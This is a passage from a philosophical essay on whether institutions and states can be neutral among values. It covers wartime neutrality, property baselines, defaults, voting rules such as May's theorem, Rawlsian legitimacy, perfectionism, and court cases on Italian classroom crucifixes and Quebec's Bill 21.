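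Whether staying out is neutral then depends on whether failing to help counts as hindering. Raz discussed the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, using the example of Uruguay, which had no trade or other relations with either country. Suppose Uruguay could export something that both armies use but only Somalia lacks. If not helping is hindering, Uruguay hinders Somalia by exporting nothing, and it must start supplying Somalia to be neutral. On the ordinary understanding, though, a country breaches its neutrality if it starts sending military supplies to one side after the fighting begins.

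Wojciech Sadurski replied that countries go to war with rational expectations about who will supply them, and that a country which meets those expectations hinders nobody. Iwasa objects that expectations vary with people's assumptions, so we can't always use them to determine which action is neutral. That is true, but it doesn't affect Sadurski's answer to the original case, since Somalia had no grounds for expecting help from Uruguay.

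Expectations are less helpful when the third country was already trading with one side. Wengler, in *The Meaning of Neutrality in Peacetime*, describes a country that supplied only one of the two before the war, perhaps because the other bought the same goods elsewhere. Continuing to trade strengthens its old customer, while stopping weakens that customer when it needs the goods most. Raz made this problem the second part of his case against neutrality. He argued that judging whether someone acts neutrally requires a baseline, that different baselines give conflicting answers, and that there is no rational reason to favour one over another.

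International law deals with the problem by setting different baselines for different goods. According to Wengler, a neutral government may not supply arms to a country at war, even if it regularly did so before the war, but it may supply food as long as it isn't trying to support one side. Raz draws a roughly similar distinction. Comprehensive neutrality requires helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to the conflict, while narrow neutrality requires this only for things they want only because of the conflict. A country that keeps selling grain to one side meets the narrow standard but not the comprehensive one.

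Although such rules are conventions, they can do what Raz thought reason could not. A government that knew all along that its arms imports would stop in wartime cannot fairly accuse the exporter of turning against it. But this works only while states accept and follow the convention. Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law*, notes the view that the United Nations system of collective security no longer permits mandatory neutrality. *The Principle of Separation and the Law of Neutrality* describes states' arms shipments to Ukraine as an indisputable breach of the traditional duty of impartiality, and reports that some scholars now think the traditional law obsolete.

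### Existing property rules as a baseline

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakery employees to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts that the judges split five to four and that the majority relied on liberty of contract. Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the decision took sides between bakers and their employers, though it can look like a refusal to do so. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) summarizes his argument. Sunstein thought the judges mistook the market under the common law, meaning judge-made rules on property, contract and injury, for a part of nature, then used it as the baseline and treated any law that redistributed from there as a departure from neutrality.

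The bakers' bargaining position already depended on the state. A baker who refused to work a twelve-hour day could not simply take food from the shelves for his family, because the police would have arrested him for theft. Who bears the loss from an accident also depends on the state. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) quote the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed on a car crash in which the victim gets no compensation. The state has given the driver a right to be free of liability, and it will stop the victim's friends if they try to take compensation by force.

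The Supreme Court said something similar in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. The Court upheld the order and said that doing nothing and letting the orchards suffer would have been "none the less a choice".

Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history, and the Court of that period did accept some large changes to the common law. In 1917, for example, it upheld a New York law that made employers pay for workplace injuries even when they were not at fault. Sunstein's philosophical point doesn't depend on what the judges were thinking in 1905, but it shows only that someone who uses existing property rules as a neutral baseline has to say why those rules are fair. It doesn't show that the rules are unfair, and a critic who proposes a different baseline, such as an equal division of wealth, has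 to defend that one too.

### Defaults

An employer who offers a pension plan must decide what happens to employees who never return the form. Sunstein and Thaler argue that nobody in this position can avoid influencing other people's choices. In their main example, a cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food in the order she thinks best for them, at random, in the order that will make them fattest, or to match what they would choose on their own. The last option may be impossible, though it sounds the most neutral, because if customers' choices depend on the order, they may have no independent choices for her to match.

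Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, measured how strong this influence can be by comparing employees at a large US company before and after a change to its 401(k) plan, a retirement account offered by employers. Before the change, employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled them unless they opted out. None of the plan's economic features changed, yet initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%, according to Sunstein and Thaler's report of the study. Most of those enrolled also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, and many kept the default investment as well, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea suggested that some employees took the default as advice.

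It is unclear which default helps employees more, because automatic enrolment gets more people to save but leaves some of them saving less than they would have chosen to. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes a passage in which Madrian and Shea report simulations where automatic enrolment lowered total savings after a few years, because so many people stayed at the low default rate.

Laws set defaults as well. Sunstein and Thaler describe two neighbouring states that let drivers choose between cheaper car insurance and a full right to sue after an accident. In New Jersey the default was the cheaper policy, and about 20% of drivers bought the full right to sue. In Pennsylvania the default included that right, and 75% kept it.

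An employer could refuse to set a default and make every employee tick yes or no. This avoids guessing what people want, but Sunstein and Thaler point out that some people would rather not choose, and Sunstein argues elsewhere that forcing them to choose is itself paternalistic. Requiring a choice also affects the result. It produced more enrolment than the old sign-up system and less than automatic enrolment.

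Sunstein and Thaler conclude that some paternalism is inevitable, but their examples establish only that some influence on people's choices is inevitable. They define a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices for their own good. A cafeteria director who puts out food in the order it arrives from the kitchen influences what people eat without attempting to. An essay in Cato Unbound objects that the claim of inevitability is itself a framing, because people tend to accept the description of a problem they are given.

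Influence can be unavoidable without being intended, so the director can be neutral in her aim, though not in her effects. If she reads the research on how the order affects what customers eat and keeps putting the desserts first because they arrive first, she still isn't trying to make anyone eat them. But she has decided that the kitchen's convenience matters more than the customers' diet, and a customer can ask her to defend that.

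### Letting things happen

People who defend inaction often rely on the idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot illustrated this distinction in the 1980s with a pair of cases. In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide drive past a sixth person who also needs help. In the other, the sixth person lies trapped on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Most people accept the first and are appalled by the second, though one person dies and five live in both.

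James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance, and another man who comes to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and stands ready to push him under if he recovers. The second man only lets the boy drown, but he seems just as wicked. Foot's side can reply that the difference may matter in some cases but not all. Either way, the second man was not neutral about whether the boy lived, even though he did nothing.

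Sorting actions from omissions can also require a baseline. Jeff McMahan (1993) described a firefighter who sets up a net for a falling man and then moves it to catch two others. The firefighter lets the man die, but if the man's enemy had taken the net away, we would say that the enemy killed him. The net moves in the same way in both cases, so the difference must be who was providing the help. By the same reasoning, a country that stops its own grain exports withdraws help, whereas a country that blockades another's exports does harm. This defends inaction better than convention alone does, because it explains why someone might be less responsible for the outcome.

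Someone who is less to blame for not acting is not necessarily neutral. Most people would blame Montefiore's father less for staying out of the quarrel than for hitting the weaker child himself. But a stranger in the park could walk past the same quarrel without being accused of siding with the older child, while the father can't, because he is responsible for both children. A library board is in the father's position. The local baker can decline to have a view on the library's closing day, but the board has to run the library on some timetable, and it keeps the old one if it never discusses the matter.

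Even abstaining from a vote can help one side. Wengler wondered whether a permanently neutral country could belong to the United Nations, since it would have to take sides there by voting or by abstaining. The effect of abstaining depends on the voting rule. Suppose four members of a nine-member board vote for a proposal, three vote against it and two abstain. If the proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, it passes with four out of seven. If it needs a majority of all members, it falls one vote short, and each abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

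### What a neutral voting rule is

With more than two parties, an institution may be unable to affect everyone equally even if it tries. Iwasa imagines people who want different amounts of a public good, measured on a single scale. If one wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is five away from each. If a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could come close to equality by providing 1,000, but nobody wants that. Iwasa concludes that neutrality is almost impossible. His example could equally be a reason to stop measuring neutrality by how close each person comes to getting what they want. If the three voted between pairs of amounts, 1 would beat every other amount by at least two votes to one. The third person would get what she wants because her preferred amount lies between the other two, even though nobody had set out to please her.

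Voting theorists define neutrality in this way, by how a rule handles the options. A rule is neutral if swapping the names of two options on every ballot also swaps them in the result. It is anonymous if the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions:

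1. It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of ballots.
2. It is anonymous.
3. It is neutral.
4. It is positively responsive. If an option is winning or tied, and one voter shifts towards it while nobody shifts away, it wins.

To prove this, suppose that as many voters prefer x as prefer y, and the rest are indifferent. If we swap x and y on every ballot, each side still has the same number of supporters, so by anonymity the result stays the same. By neutrality it must also reverse. Only a tie stays the same when reversed, so the result is a tie. Now suppose that x has more supporters than y. If the extra supporters were indifferent, the result would be a tie. If they then switch back to x one at a time, the first breaks the tie in favour of x, and the others keep x ahead. The same argument works for y.

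Neutrality and anonymity alone do not single out majority voting. A perverse rule that made the less popular option win would also satisfy both, and only positive responsiveness excludes it. Some other familiar rules are not neutral in May's sense. Suppose the library closes on Sunday and the board needs six of its nine votes to change the day. If five members want Wednesday and four want Sunday, Sunday stays. If we swap the names of the days, five want Sunday and four want Wednesday, and Sunday still stays. The procedure therefore has a built-in preference for whatever is already in place. There can be good reasons for that, since staff plan their lives around the timetable.

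May's kind of neutrality also does not guarantee anything about who wins. If every year 60% of a town's voters prefer a Sunday closing to a Saturday one, the Saturday voters always lose, even though majority voting treats both days the same.

### Three neutral rules and three winners

With three options, neutral rules can give different results. Suppose the nine board members must choose to close on Sunday (A), Wednesday (B) or Tuesday (C), and they rank the days as follows.

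| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, A wins with four votes to B's three and C's two. Under a runoff between the top two, C drops out, its two supporters move to B, and B beats A by five to four. Under pairwise majority voting, which compares the days two at a time, C wins because it beats A by five to four and B by six to three.

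All three rules are anonymous and, ties aside, neutral, and none mentions Sundays. They differ over what makes a day the board's choice: having the most first-choice votes, winning a runoff between the top two, or beating each other day one-on-one. A defender of pairwise voting can point out that most of the board prefers either of the other days to A, the plurality winner. A defender of plurality can answer that C is the first choice of only two people. They disagree about values, though not about religion or rest.

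If the chair has seen the ballots, she can choose the voting rule that produces the day she wants. When the board fixes the rule before anyone knows how the members will vote, its choice still rests on a view about what counts as support, but not on a preference between the days.

### Drawing lots

Majority voting leaves ties unsettled, and no rule can always pick a winner without using chance while staying both anonymous (treating all voters alike) and neutral (treating all options alike). Suppose that only Ann and Bob vote, Ann for Tuesday and Bob for Wednesday, and the rule picks Tuesday. If they exchange ballots, anonymity requires the result to remain Tuesday. But exchanging the ballots has the same effect as swapping the names of the days, so neutrality requires Wednesday. A group can break the tie by giving the chair a casting vote, which violates anonymity, or by keeping the old day,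 which violates neutrality. A coin toss preserves both, in the sense that each voter and each day has the same chance.

A lottery prevents favouritism by excluding all reasons, including good ones. If a draw decided between Tuesday and Wednesday, the deaf children might lose Tuesday, the only day their group can meet.

The board must also decide what to equalise. Drawing one of the three days from a hat gives each day the same chance, while a lottery weighted by support, like the one De Vries proposed, gives each member the same influence on the odds. People care a great deal about this difference when lives are at stake. John Taurek (1977) imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one man who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. A lottery weighted by numbers would give the five a chance of 5/6, and someone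 who thinks the number of lives decides the matter would save the five without a lottery.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls used three cases to explain when a result is fair simply because of how people reached it. When one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, we know independently of the procedure that equal slices are fair, and the procedure reliably produces them. In a criminal trial, we know independently that only the guilty should be convicted, but no procedure guarantees it. In a series of fair bets, there is no independent standard, and any distribution of winnings is fair as long as the gamblers actually followed the rules. Rawls called this last case pure procedural justice. It also requires fair starting conditions, such as unloaded dice and players who chose to play.

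A random draw between two equally suitable closing days could be like the bets. It is more like the trial if there is a right answer that the draw might miss, and people who disagree about the closing day often disagree about whether there is one. A parent of one of the deaf children thinks Wednesday is the right answer, and won't consider Tuesday fair just because it was drawn at random.

### Agreeing on how to decide

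Stuart Hampshire thought that procedures could unite people who will never agree about the good. In *Justice Is Conflict* (2000), he argued that ideals of a good life and a just society will always clash, but that nearly every society has some practice of hearing both sides before deciding, in courts, councils or parliaments. He traced this practice to the way a single person weighs reasons for and against something. A Christian and an atheist both do this when they deliberate, so each can see the point of hearing both sides without adopting the other's ideals.

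Jeremy Waldron made a related case for voting in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). People who share a town need common rules even when they disagree about what those rules should be. He argued that majority voting respects them because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving it more than anyone else's. A resident who loses the vote can therefore accept the result as binding while still thinking it wrong.

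David Estlund objected that if fairness between opinions were all that mattered, a town could choose between them by tossing a coin. Most people would reject this even though a coin toss is perfectly even-handed, which suggests that they also value voting because it responds to reasons or is more likely to produce good decisions. People can dispute these further values.

Thomas Christiano raised a more serious problem for Waldron, which is that people disagree about procedures as well as outcomes. If disagreement about religion is a reason to settle the closing day by a vote, disagreement about voting seems to be a reason to settle the procedure by some other means, and so on without end.

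Suppose the nine board members all know the ballots and vote on which rule to use. Each member will rank the rules by the day each rule would produce. Four members will therefore rank plurality first, pairwise voting second and the runoff third, and the others will likewise follow their own rankings of the days. Whichever of the three rules they use for this vote will win, and another round of voting would give the same result.

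The regress stops when people have a reason to accept a procedure whatever result it gives today. The board may have adopted pairwise voting ten years ago to settle a quarrel about carpets, and the members may have kept it because each of them has won some votes and lost others. If a member then loses the vote about the closing day, she loses under a rule she accepts, and it would be odd to say that the others have imposed their values on her. A resident who had no say in the rule, or who belongs to a minority that loses every time, can fairly say that she never accepted it. And a resident who believes that God has already settled the day will object to holding the vote at all, because it treats a commandment as one of three options.

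## Whether a state can avoid imposing values

The fifth step of the argument is that an institution which acts non-neutrally on others imposes its values on them. This step matters most when the institution is a state. A library board can make life awkward for a resident it has outvoted, but a state can fine her or lock her up, and few people can escape a state's laws by moving away.

An institution does not impose a value on people who already accept it, so acting on values does not always mean imposing them. But a state almost never acts on values that everyone accepts. A cigarette tax favours health over the pleasure of smoking, and some smokers will think the state should leave that choice to them. Even a law against theft, which takes no side between religions or ways of life, forces people who think private property is illegitimate to respect it.

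Most philosophers who defend state neutrality accept that a state has to impose some values. They argue that it should not impose values that belong to one disputed view of the good life, and they defend this in two main ways.

### Reasons that citizens can accept

One defence is about legitimacy, or when a state has the right to make people obey.

1. Laws are coercive, and most people cannot easily leave the state that makes them.
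2. A state may coerce its citizens only for reasons they could reasonably accept as free and equal members of society.
3. Reasonable people who think freely will always disagree about what makes a life good.
4. So some reasonable citizens could reject any reason that depends on a particular view of the good life.
5. The state should therefore not justify its laws by such reasons.

John Rawls gave this argument its best-known form in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He supported the third premise with what he called the burdens of judgement: the evidence on such questions is complex, and people weigh it differently, partly because of their experience of life. A Catholic and an atheist can therefore disagree without either being stupid or selfish.

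Larmore's principle of respect for persons supports the second premise. Someone who obeys a law only to avoid prison uses her reason, but only to work out which option will hurt less. Larmore thinks the state respects her as a reasoning person only if she too could see reason to accept its principles.

Rawls applied the requirement mainly to constitutions and basic questions of justice, so a parliament could still fund an art gallery because its members thought art was valuable. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), applies it to ordinary laws and subsidies as well.

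"Could reasonably accept" is a weaker condition than "accepts". For Rawls, reasonable citizens are willing to cooperate on fair terms and recognise that others may disagree with them in good faith. Quong builds the theory explicitly around such people. A believer who wants the state to enforce his faith keeps his legal rights, but the state does not need to find a reason that would satisfy him. The argument is meant to show that the state may impose religious freedom on him.

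### A fair chance to live by one's own view

Alan Patten's defence is about fairness, and depends less on coercion.

1. People have a strong interest in living by the conception of the good that they actually hold.
2. The state owes each of them a fair opportunity to do so.
3. If the state helps one conception more than its rivals, it normally leaves people who hold the rivals with less than a fair opportunity.
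4. So the state has a reason to help or hinder rival conceptions equally.

The two defences can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. Suppose a government puts a Christmas tree in every town square because shopkeepers expect it to bring in customers. The reason is commercial, so the policy passes the legitimacy test. Patten could still ask what the government does for towns where many people celebrate Diwali. But his argument provides only a reason for equal treatment, which serious enough drawbacks could outweigh, while the legitimacy argument rules out certain justifications altogether.

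### What Rawls conceded about effects

Neither defence implies that every way of life will do equally well. Rawls thought that any just constitution would influence which religions and philosophies keep their followers, and that trying to counteract this was futile. He gave up neutrality of effects as impracticable, and was wary of the word "neutrality" because it suggests equal effects. He also agreed with Isaiah Berlin that no society can make room for every way of life.

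Rawls discussed religious groups that want to keep their children apart from the modern world. He wanted schools to teach these children their rights, including that leaving their religion is not a crime. The schools would not teach that an independent life is better than an obedient one, but Rawls accepted that learning their rights might have much the same effect on some of the children, and that this might be regrettable.

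If a daughter leaves the community after such lessons, her father suffers the consequences of a value judgement he may never have accepted. Rawls can truthfully say that the state was not trying to draw her away and that it gave a reason other citizens could share, but the state still imposed that judgement on him.

### Nagel on individualism

Nagel argued that Rawls's starting point, the "original position", is not neutral, partly because of what people in it would choose. Since they don't know their own conception of the good, they try to secure "primary goods" such as liberty, opportunity and income, which Rawls assumed would be useful to anyone. Nagel objected that these goods are more useful for some lives than for others. They help a person pursue a private plan, but are less useful to someone who believes that people can live well only in a particular kind of society.

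A man may believe that a good life is possible only in a town where everyone keeps the sabbath. Extra income and freedom of worship let him keep it himself, but he also needs his neighbours to keep it, and their liberty allows them to refuse. A chess player does not face this problem because he needs only one opponent.

Rawls answered that the man may join others who share his beliefs and live with them as strictly as they like. This allows him a congregation, but not a town that keeps the sabbath. Rawls later described primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, and no longer claimed that they serve every purpose equally. This change made his position more consistent, but with it he conceded much of Nagel's point, because the new account starts from a view of citizens that the sabbath-keeper may reject.

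### States that promote good lives

Perfectionists, in political philosophy, hold that a state may promote good lives because they are good. They don't usually want it to force anyone to live that way. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that an autonomous life has value only if people spend it on worthwhile things, and that they need a range of such things to choose from. Many of these options depend on shared practices. Nobody can marry in a society with no practice of marriage. Raz thought that some practices people cherish will disappear if the state refuses to support them. He recommended mild measures, such as honours for artists, grants for community centres and heavier taxes on some kinds of leisure.

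Taxes are still coercive, and Quong also objects that if the state pays for a theatre instead of giving people the money, it seems to assume that they would not spend it well. He considers this paternalistic, and a failure to treat citizens as able to run their own lives. The objection applies less well when people all want a theatre but each waits for the rest to pay for it, because the state can then fund it without doubting anyone's judgement. But in that case the state can justify the theatre by what people want, and doesn't need to claim that drama is good for them.

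In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher disputed the assumption that people lose autonomy when the state shapes their preferences. He argued that autonomy consists in responding to reasons, and that a person can come to respond to them whatever first got her interested. A teenager might go to a concert only because the government gave her a free ticket, and ten years later love Schubert because she hears what is good in the music. Her love of Schubert is as much her own as if an aunt had taken her. But the state, unlike an aunt, can tax people who prefer football to pay for the ticket, so Sher's reply deals with autonomy better than with fairness.

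Richard Arneson once defended neutrality but rejected it in *Liberal Neutrality on the Good: An Autopsy* (2003). He argued that some claims about the good may be as well supported as claims about what is right, and that if so, the state has no general reason to act on one kind and ignore the other. He also disputed Larmore's account of respect, arguing that we respect people as rational agents by treating them as the best reasons require, even if they don't currently see those reasons. He did not think fairness requires a state to help worthless projects as much as worthwhile ones.

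This argument is strong if the state knows which projects are worthwhile. Governments often don't, and a minister who is wrong about the good life can waste many people's time. But ministers are also wrong about justice, so a general distrust of governments is a reason for caution on both subjects.

In *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022), Collis Tahzib argues that the state should promote flourishing lives, which he explains in terms of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence. He agrees with defenders of neutrality that the state owes reasonable citizens reasons they can accept, but he counts citizens as reasonable only if they are committed to helping create the conditions for such lives. Reasons that appeal to excellence can then satisfy the legitimacy test. Someone who thinks the pursuit of excellence is vanity does not count as reasonable for Tahzib, much as the believer in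 an enforced faith does not for Quong.

None of these perfectionists claims that the state can be neutral. In many cases, they would accept the fifth step of the argument but deny that it is a criticism.

### Disagreement about justice

Critics of the legitimacy argument also raise the asymmetry objection. They point out that people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about the good life. Citizens who think carefully and in good faith reach opposite conclusions about abortion, inheritance tax and criminal punishment. If reasonable disagreement bars the state from acting on a view of the good, it should also bar the state from acting on a view of justice, and then the state could hardly pass any laws.

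Quong replies that there are two kinds of disagreement. In a "justificatory" disagreement, people share basic premises but draw different conclusions from them. In a "foundational" one, they share no premises that could settle the matter. Two citizens who argue about inheritance tax may both want everyone to have a fair start in life but disagree about whether the tax helps. A Carmelite nun and an atheist who argue about the value of a life of prayer may share no such premise. Quong holds that disagreements about the good life are often foundational, but that reasonable citizens' disagreements about justice are always justificatory, because he counts as reasonable only people who already accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens.

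If a state taxes an estate for the sake of equal opportunity, it acts on a value that the heir shares, and she can use that value to argue against the tax. The atheist who has to pay for the nun's convent has no such argument, because he rejects the premise about prayer. The state therefore treats the two differently, even though it overrules both.

But the two kinds of disagreement don't correspond neatly to the two subjects. Opera lovers and jazz lovers may agree about why music matters and disagree only about which form deserves the larger grant, which is a justificatory disagreement about the good. A strict libertarian may deny that the state should promote equal opportunity at all. Quong can say that she still accepts fair cooperation but interprets it differently, which understates her disagreement, or he can classify her as unreasonable, which makes his claim true by definition. Timothy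 Fowler and Zofia Stemplowska renewed the objection against him in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (2015).

Quong's reply justifies treating disputes about justice and disputes about the good somewhat differently, since a state owes people something different when it shares no premises with them. It doesn't justify a general rule that the state may act on disputed views of justice but never on disputed views of the good. The objection is weaker against Patten, because he admits his theory starts from a contestable view about fairness.

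### Crucifixes in Italian classrooms

Soile Lautsi's two sons went to a state school in Abano Terme, in northern Italy, where every classroom had a crucifix on the wall. In 2002 her husband raised the matter with the school's governors, who voted ten to two to keep the religious symbols. Royal decrees of the 1920s required the crucifixes. In a 1922 circular, a government ministry had called removing them an attack on "the dominant religion of the State", but by the time Lautsi sued, Italy had a secular constitution and needed another reason to keep them.

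In 2005, the administrative court of the Veneto region held that the cross displayed in state-school classrooms represented liberty, equality and tolerance, and that, correctly understood, it "does not impose or prescribe anything". The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Lautsi and Others v. Italy* (2011) quotes the decision at length. The Italian judges wrote that every religion except Christianity, properly understood, tends by its nature to exclude unbelievers, and they concluded that the cross could not exclude anyone. A Muslim parent could hardly regard this reasoning as neutral, since it favours Christianity over other religions.

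The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case twice. In *Lautsi v. Italy* (2009), the Italian government argued that the cross had an ethical meaning non-Christians could share, that nobody had to pray to it or even look at it, and that keeping it was partly a compromise with Christian political parties. All seven judges held that Italy had violated parents' right to an education for their children that respects the parents' convictions, read together with freedom of religion. According to an account of the ruling carried by Indymedia UK (2009), the judges reasoned that a state must not impose beliefs in places where people depend on it, and that it owed pupils "confessional neutrality" because they had to attend school whatever their religion.

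The court's Grand Chamber reversed this in 2011 by fifteen votes to two, as Borelli recounts in *The Decision of the Grand Chamber*. The majority agreed that the crucifix was above all a religious symbol, and that it made the country's majority religion more visible in schools. But they found no evidence that a crucifix on the wall influenced pupils. They called it an essentially passive symbol, unlike religious teaching, and noted that Italian schools let pupils wear headscarves and did not require anyone to study Christianity. The decision to keep it therefore fell within the discretion the court leaves to each state. The two dissenters, Judges Malinverni and Kalaydjieva, thought that compulsory schooling required stricter neutrality.

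The finding about influence is hard to reconcile with Italy's own defence of the crucifix. The country's highest administrative court had credited the crucifix with "a highly educational symbolic function", which suggests that it does affect pupils. The finding also seems inconsistent with a 2001 decision in which the European court called a Swiss primary-school teacher's headscarf a "powerful external symbol" and rejected her challenge to a ban on it. The Grand Chamber answered that the Swiss authorities had imposed the ban to protect the neutrality of schools. In both cases the court let the national authorities decide and rejected the minority's objection.

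So the 2011 ruling permits Italy to hang crucifixes but doesn't establish that doing so is neutral. On Patten's view it clearly isn't, because the state displays one religion's symbol and no others. The legitimacy argument is less decisive. An atheist could understand political compromise as a reason for the crucifixes and might even accept it. It is also not obvious that a symbol coerces anybody, although the law requiring children to attend school does. Perfectionists have no special reason to side with Italy, since Raz or Tahzib would want to know how the crucifix helps pupils to live well.

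### The bare wall

Italy argued in 2009 that a ruling requiring the school to take the crucifix down would itself give secularism a fixed content, when European states disagree about what secularism involves. Joseph Weiler, a law professor who represented eight other governments before the Grand Chamber, argued that the main religious division in Europe today is between religious and secular people, not between Catholics and Protestants, and that the state favours the secular side when it bans religious symbols from a wall. He said that black would be a neutral colour in a society of red, yellow and blue groups, but not once a group had adopted black as its own. Judge Ann Power, who voted with the majority, also wrote that a preference for secularism over other world views is not neutral.

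Weiler is right that secularism can be a conviction. The Grand Chamber treated Lautsi's secularism as one, which allowed her to rely on her right as a parent. But a bare wall is not a secularist emblem. In a 2015 case about a mayor in Saguenay, Quebec, who opened council meetings with a prayer, the Supreme Court of Canada held that declaring the council's work to be based on a denial of God would be as unacceptable as the prayer, whereas silence expressed no position. Lautsi had not asked for a plaque saying that there is no God, which would be the atheist's equivalent of a crucifix.

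A bare wall can still please one family more than another, since Lautsi gets the classroom she wants and her Catholic neighbour doesn't. But the neighbour is missing the state's help in expressing her faith to her children, which no other family gets either. Lautsi objects that, with a crucifix on the wall, the state expresses her neighbour's faith to her sons. The bare wall is therefore more neutral than the crucifix by the standard of equal treatment.

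A state that removes a crucifix is harder to describe as silent on religion than one that never hung it. A woman who sat under the crucifix as a girl may take its removal as a judgement on her religion, even if a newcomer would see only an empty wall. Her complaint deserves more weight if the crucifix was a fair baseline, but decrees from a time when Catholicism was the state religion are weak evidence that it was.

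Bavaria and Italy have tried other solutions. Bavaria has kept crucifixes in its classrooms since 1995, but a head teacher must look for an amicable arrangement if parents object for serious reasons. In 2021 Italy's Court of Cassation reinterpreted the old decree, so that a school community may choose whether to display a crucifix, can put other symbols beside it, and should try to accommodate those who disagree. These arrangements let more people influence what is on the wall, but they also require families who object to say so, which may be uncomfortable in a small town.

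### Quebec's ban on religious symbols

Since 2019, Quebec's Act respecting the laicity of the State, usually called Bill 21, has barred public school teachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec says the law separates religion from government and protects a secularism essential to its identity, according to Inquisitr's *Canada's Supreme Court upholds most of Quebec's Bill 21* (2026).

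There is a serious case for the law. A state acts through its employees, and a child who must sit in front of a teacher all year can't avoid seeing what the teacher wears. Many public employers forbid political badges for a similar reason, though few of them doubt that people with strong political views can do their jobs. The Catholic Church ran much of Quebec's schooling well into the twentieth century. The law applies to crosses as well as headscarves, and the province removed a crucifix from its own legislative chamber in the year it passed the law.

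But religions do not all ask the same of their followers. A Catholic teacher can leave her cross at home without breaking any rule of her church, but a Muslim woman who believes she must cover her hair has to give up either the scarf or the job. In *The Supreme Court's dissenters on the law's "terrible dilemma"* (2026), the journalist Paul Wells writes that the law's main practical effect is to keep Muslim women who wear head coverings from teaching in public schools. Whether this counts as unequal treatment or only as an unequal effect depends on whether one describes the hindrance as the loss of a permission, which applies to every religion, or as the loss of a career, which only some believers face.

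The law also requires the state to decide what counts as religious. Two teachers may wear the same scarf, one for her faith and the other because she likes it, and an official has to work out which of them is breaking the law. A researcher at the BC Humanist Association, which intervened in the case on behalf of secularists, argued that a government that decides what is religious and then bans it "is not neutral".

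On 27 November 2026, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Quebec's secularism law in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), largely because Quebec had invoked the notwithstanding clause. The clause lets a legislature override certain constitutional rights, including freedom of religion. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Wagner's opinion that a valid override needs no "substantive justification". All seven judges who heard the case struck down the law's ban on face coverings for members of the legislature, because it infringed democratic rights that the clause cannot override. Four judges held that the constitution's guarantee of equal rights for men and women could not defeat the override. The other three disagreed and would have struck down the law's central provisions.

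The ruling therefore does not establish that Bill 21 is neutral. Justices Karakatsanis, Kasirer and O'Bonsawin would have declared that the ban on symbols unjustifiably infringes freedom of religion and equality, although the override keeps it in force, according to the court's summary quoted in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (Hartery, 2026). Justice Martin directly rejected the defence based on neutrality. In a passage that the BC Humanist Association's *'Canadians rights at risk' with Bill 21 decision* reproduces, she contrasted the law with the Saguenay case, in which the mayor had imposed Catholicism on others with his prayer. She wrote that "the mere wearing of a religious symbol involves no such imposition", because everyone else remains free to wear their own symbol or none.

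Martin's contrast explains why someone can object to both the Italian crucifix and the Quebec ban. A crucifix on a state-owned wall is the state's expression, whereas a headscarf belongs to the teacher, and pupils can usually tell that her employer did not choose it. The argument is weaker where an official exercises force in the state's name. In 2008 a Quebec commission led by Gérard Bouchard and Charles Taylor advised against a general ban but recommended one for judges, prosecutors, police officers and prison guards. A man under arrest may care a good deal about whether the officer seems to belong to a rival faith. But this concern is still about appearances, and the state could answer it by showing that its officers treat everyone alike.

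### What a state can truthfully say

Italy does not make pupils pray to the crucifix, but its classrooms still favour a religion. Quebec bans the symbols of every religion, yet it does not leave religion alone, because it enforces a disputed view of how a secular official should look. A liberal state enforces some values on everyone, such as personal safety, religious freedom and equal citizenship. At most, it can claim to take no position on which religion is true or whether a life of prayer is better than a life of chess. That claim is accurate only if its subsidies, holidays and symbols are consistent with it, and it does not guarantee that prayer and chess will do equally well.

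The state also has to decide whom it must convince. Rawls and Quong say it should look for reasons that reasonable citizens could accept. People outside that group live under the same laws, and if the government can't find a reason they would accept, it can still tell them its own. Limiting the group to citizens also excludes many immigrants. The Veneto court wanted the crucifix to teach openness to pupils from outside the European Union, many of whose parents had no vote on what the state taught.

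Bill 21's override lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, as Quebec has already done once. At each renewal, a teacher who wears a headscarf can ask for the government's reasons, but the majority can still outvote her.

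## Business firms and central banks

A company has less power over people than a state does, since customers who dislike what it stands for can usually shop elsewhere. Its managers may also deny that they impose values, saying they are only trying to make money for the owners. Some employers say they favour no belief because all staff follow the same dress code, and some central banks say they buy companies' bonds only in the proportions the market already holds.

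### Friedman on spending other people's money

Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that executives impose values when they pursue social aims, not when they pursue profit.

1. A corporate executive works for the owners and should run the business as they wish.
2. Owners generally wish to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.
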